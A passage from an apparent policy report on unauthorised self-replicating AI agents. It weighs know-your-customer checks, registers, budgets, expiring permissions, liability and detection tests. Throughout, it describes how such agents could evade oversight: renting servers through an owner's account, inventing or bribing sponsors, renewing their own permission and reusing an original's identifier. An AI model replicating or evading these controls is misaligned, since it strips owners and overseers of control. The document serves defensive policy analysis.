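| Registration of copies | A copy missing from the register | Firms that start and stop many copies | Suppliers and customers who never consult the register |
| Spending limits | An order that would break the budget | Firms whose needs change suddenly | Cheap copies, and money the agent earns itself |
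| Authorisation that lapses | An agent whose owner has died or lost interest | Every owner, at every renewal | An agent that can renew its own permission |
| Liability | Nothing directly | Owners, developers and people who release agents | Defendants who can't pay or whom nobody can find |

### Checking customers

A strict know-your-customer (KYC) check would stop an agent from renting a server if it openly says that it is an AI acting alone. The agent would then have to find a sponsor or lie. The check would not affect an agent that can already use its owner's account.

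In the United States, the Department of Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 that would make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large AI models with possible uses in cyberattacks. The rule was still a proposal when the Biden administration left office a year later. According to Digi24, CNAS was still asking for new laws on identity checks in autumn 2026, so the law evidently still had a gap.

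Even if finalized, the proposal would do little about an open replicator. It was designed for foreign customers, but an American owner's agent would order through an American account. The reporting duty covers training large models, and a copy only has to run one. Hosting companies in other countries could also keep renting to anyone who paid.

The check would have to continue after the account opened, when it is hard to tell who is using it. Peter Horadan, head of the identity company Vouched, told Biometric Update that agents log in with people's usernames and passwords and that websites "have no way to tell agents apart from humans". Vouched sells a product for this, so he has a reason to overstate the problem. The company's own figures for agents' share of its customers' traffic range from 0.5% to 16%. But even if every website could spot agents, the replication problem would remain,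 because spotting an agent does not show whether it has its owner's permission.

For the same reason, the CAPTCHAs that *Self-Sovereign Agent* suggests for sensitive transactions would probably not work as intended. These puzzles, which websites use to keep out software, would stop a firm's purchasing agent along with a rogue one. The paper also suggests making fully automated participation more expensive, which could work better. For example, hosting companies could take a refundable deposit of $1,000 from any customer without a verified person behind the account. An agent with a surplus of $50 a day would then need another 20 days to save for each copy, while an honest firm could avoid the deposit by giving its director's name.

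Naming a responsible person is more useful if that person must also know how many copies are running, be reachable when something goes wrong, and be able to stop them. Current records don't make it easy to find this person. Participants in a workshop described in IST's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* warned of a "traceability crisis", because login and record-keeping systems assume that an identifiable human takes each action. The requirement also achieves little if one nominee can be the responsible person for 4,000 companies, so limiting the number of agents per person might matter more than the form that person signs.

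### Registering copies

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a register that would link every agent to one or more identified legal persons. Each agent would carry its legal terms in a form that software can evaluate before the agent acts. If the responsible person withdrew permission, the agent would lose its authority everywhere that used the register. A firm's replication policy would cover routine copies, so the firm could still add fifty servers to its website during a sale without filing a form for each one.

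Each copy would also need its own identity. The Cipher Brief's *AI Agents Need Accountability That Travels With Them* describes advice from Anthropic that every running instance of an agent should have a unique identifier that is very hard to forge, appears in logs, and can be replaced or cancelled by an administrator. An unauthorised copy might still use its original's identifier. The two would then appear to be one agent unless somebody noticed that it was active in two countries at the same time. A single company could notice this easily, but two hosting companies that didn't share records might never do so. The Cipher Brief warns about losing track of agents in this way when they move between organisations.

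The proposal lists participants outside the framework as one of its limits. An open replicator needs only one hosting company that doesn't ask for registration. But the replicator's customers can also refuse to deal with it. In the earlier example, customers' spending could support six copies. If half of that spending came from customers who hired only registered agents, the rest would support three. Registration could therefore reduce the number of copies even if nobody found any of them, although it wouldn't affect an agent funded by its owner.

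Unregistered agents would also be common at first, and most would be harmless. According to the proposal, most organisations already contain agents that nobody has approved, often without the directors' knowledge. An inspector who found an unregistered agent would usually learn that an employee was using it to finish reports faster.

### Budgets and renewals

A spending limit works best against copies that run large models. A copy that rents two H100s at the prices used earlier costs at least $3,600 a month, so an agent with a monthly limit of $2,000 couldn't start one. A scaffold-only copy might cost only a few dollars a month for its server, plus its spending on the model. The owner could block that copy by limiting the number of servers instead. Either limit protects only the accounts it covers, and an agent with its own wallet and customers is limited only by its balance.

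Permission that expires helps when an agent's owner dies, a case the other rules handle badly because her account still has a verified name, a valid card and an entry in the register. If her permission lasts 30 days, the hosting company will suspend the agent within 30 days of her death unless her executor renews the permission. The agent in the earlier example needed 90 days to save for a copy, so it would lose its server before it could afford a second. An agent that already had a month's rent could order a second server immediately, so each new server should need its own permission.

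Owners would find this tedious. A one-minute renewal every month takes 12 minutes a year per account, or 200,000 hours a year across a million accounts. Some people will forget, and a missed email could take down a clinic's appointment system. Suspending a server and keeping its data for a few weeks would make most of those mistakes repairable.

The greater danger is that people will automate the renewals. Many website security certificates last only 90 days, and owners got tired of replacing them by hand, so software now does it. That is sensible for certificates. But if an owner asks her agent to renew its own permission, the permission will continue after she dies, and the renewals will make the account look better supervised than it is. The approval therefore has to come through something the agent can't use, such as a separate device or a call to a number the owner gave in person.

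### Making someone pay

Courts can already hold people responsible for what their AI systems do. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a 2025 Florida case in which a judge let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developers proceed. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps remain, especially for the companies that develop the models.

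Replication widens those gaps. By the time a copy of a copy causes harm, it may have changed its instructions and methods several times. The victim would have to show that the harm resulted from something the first owner or the developer did. Strict liability, which makes someone pay without proof of carelessness, would remove part of that difficulty, because the victim would only have to trace the agent to its deployer. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats strict liability as an open question and warns that it could discourage people from using agents at all if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

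The paper also argues that an owner can't escape blame by saying her agent was unpredictable. In many legal systems, it is enough that she could have foreseen the kind of harm, even if not its details. After so many published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions, she could hardly be surprised that hers did. A court might reason the same way about unauthorised copies, which would weaken the position of an owner who never looked at her bill.

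On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including one on Hugging Face. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The case is therefore mainly about the company's conduct, though how careful it needed to be depends partly on what the models could do.

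Liability may work less well on people who release AI agents than on carmakers, which are easy to identify and have assets to pay damages. Hermes, the AI agent that blogged about the CNAS report, calls liability "the one lever that has never yet failed" and gives seatbelts as an example. But *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that legal risk deters people only if somebody can identify them, and that someone who releases an agent as an experiment, or out of ideology or malice, may not care. Some sponsors also couldn't pay for the damage. A sponsor with $20,000 whose agent causes $1 million of harm can pay for only 2% of it. Compulsory insurance would help the victims and give insurers a reason to ask how many copies there were.

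When there is nobody left to sue, *Self-Sovereign Agent* suggests freezing or seizing the agent's money and keeping anyone who helped deploy it liable for the rest. This would work unusually well against an open replicator, because an agent that pays its bills from one known wallet would lose its hosting a month after losing the wallet. But a court can order a company to freeze coins only if the company controls them, which is the case for USDC but not for bitcoin.

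### What CNAS recommends

CNAS's report on sovereign agents makes eight recommendations. Hermes and Digi24 together describe most of their content. Few of the measures depend on finding a skill specific to rogue agents. The table below, which is not from CNAS, applies the same questions to these measures.

| Recommendation | What it would detect | Whom it burdens | Where it stops for an open replicator |
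|---|---|---|---|
| Developers test for sovereign agents and cover them in their safety rules | Abilities and tendencies before release | Developers and government testers | An ordinary model that passes can still replicate |
| Isolated test sites and kill switches | How agents behave when someone tries to stop them | Developers and agencies | A switch at the developer doesn't affect weights that people have downloaded |
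| Compulsory transparency and incident reports | Copies that somebody has already found | Developers | Copies that nobody has found |
| Stronger identity checks, payment systems and cybersecurity | Customers and payments with nobody behind them | Hosting and payment companies, and their customers | An owner's valid account |
| International limits on releasing open weights | Nothing directly | Researchers and firms that use open models | Models already published, and scaffold-only copies |
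| A joint group of companies and agencies | Links between accounts at different companies | The members | Companies that don't join |
| Liability for people who release sovereign agents | Nothing directly | Those people | An agent that escaped without anyone releasing it |

Limiting open weights would have the biggest downside of these measures, because many honest users would lose access to new models. It would help most in the long run, because developers could still cut off any copy that used the best models. But good open-weight models are already on thousands of computers, and an open replicator may not need the best model available to do its job.

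Mandatory incident reporting would be much cheaper. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* notes that no federal rule requires American developers to report on their internal models or on incidents involving them. A company that found an agent renting servers without permission could close the account and tell nobody. Other hosting companies would then have no reason to look for the remaining copies of the agent.

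CNAS's model for the joint group is the Conficker Working Group, which technology companies formed in 2009 to fight a computer worm. The group cut the worm off from its makers by blocking the web addresses from which it collected new instructions, although millions of computers stayed infected for years. Blocking addresses would do little to stop a rogue agent, because it doesn't wait for instructions from anyone. The group's information sharing would be more useful, because an open replicator that uses one name or one wallet at five hosting companies is easy to find once those companies compare records.

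CNAS wrote in March 2026, in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, that access control and the monitoring of actions are long-standing concerns for any software. This is encouraging for smaller companies, because much of what they would need to catch an unauthorised copy is ordinary good practice with passwords, budgets and logs.

### Looking for a missing sponsor

*Self-Sovereign Agent* also recommends watching for unusual patterns in how software orders servers. A hosting company could build a test for this, but rogue agents are presumably rare among its customers, so even a very good test would probably flag mostly legitimate ones.

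Suppose a company has 1,000,000 accounts, and agents without a sponsor run 100 of them. The company's test catches 99% of these agents and wrongly flags 1% of other users.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No sponsor | 100 | 99 |
| Sponsor | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Only about one flag in 102 is correct. At half an hour each, investigating them all would take three employees nearly a year. If the company instead closed all 10,098 flagged accounts, it would lock out 9,999 customers who had done nothing wrong. For half its flags to be correct, the test could flag only about one honest account in 10,000.

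If a second test's mistakes were independent of the first's, it would cut the 9,999 false alarms to 100 and keep 98 of the 99 real cases. But both tests would probably flag an honest firm that starts servers at night and pays in cryptocurrency. The first test alone would also become more useful if rogue agents became common. With 10,000 of them among the million accounts, half of its flags would be correct.

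An open replicator makes the problem worse because it behaves like a good customer. A test accurate enough to catch 99% of such agents may be impossible to build, since their behavior might not differ from that of other customers.

The company could instead require each account to have a live sponsor, a person who confirms through a channel the agent can't use that they still want the listed servers. This check also produces false alarms, because people ignore emails. Suppose 2% of sponsored accounts, or 19,998, miss the first request, and 99% of those answer a reminder, leaving about 200. If none of the 100 unsponsored agents can answer, the company has about 300 accounts to investigate, and a third of them are unsponsored agents.

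The sponsor check does better than the behavior test mainly because an honest customer can easily clear himself. A firm that has missed an email only has to reply, whereas a firm flagged by the behavior test must explain why it orders servers at night, and an employee must decide whether to believe it. The sponsor check also concerns what makes the agent's situation different, so the agent can't pass by being a better administrator.

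An agent can pass the check with a false sponsor. It might use its owner's phone, invent a person, or pay a small fee to someone who will confirm anything. If half of the 100 agents managed this, the check would find 50, fewer than the imaginary behavior test would. An agent that invents a sponsor would at least have to repeat the lie every month.

A careless sponsor is harder to deal with, because he is a real person who owns the account but clicks "yes" every month without reading the list of servers. If his agent added a fifth server to the four he ordered, he would confirm all five. The company could ask him to type in how many servers he expects, without showing him the number first. The answer "four" would reveal the copy, but the check would fail if he got the number from his agent.
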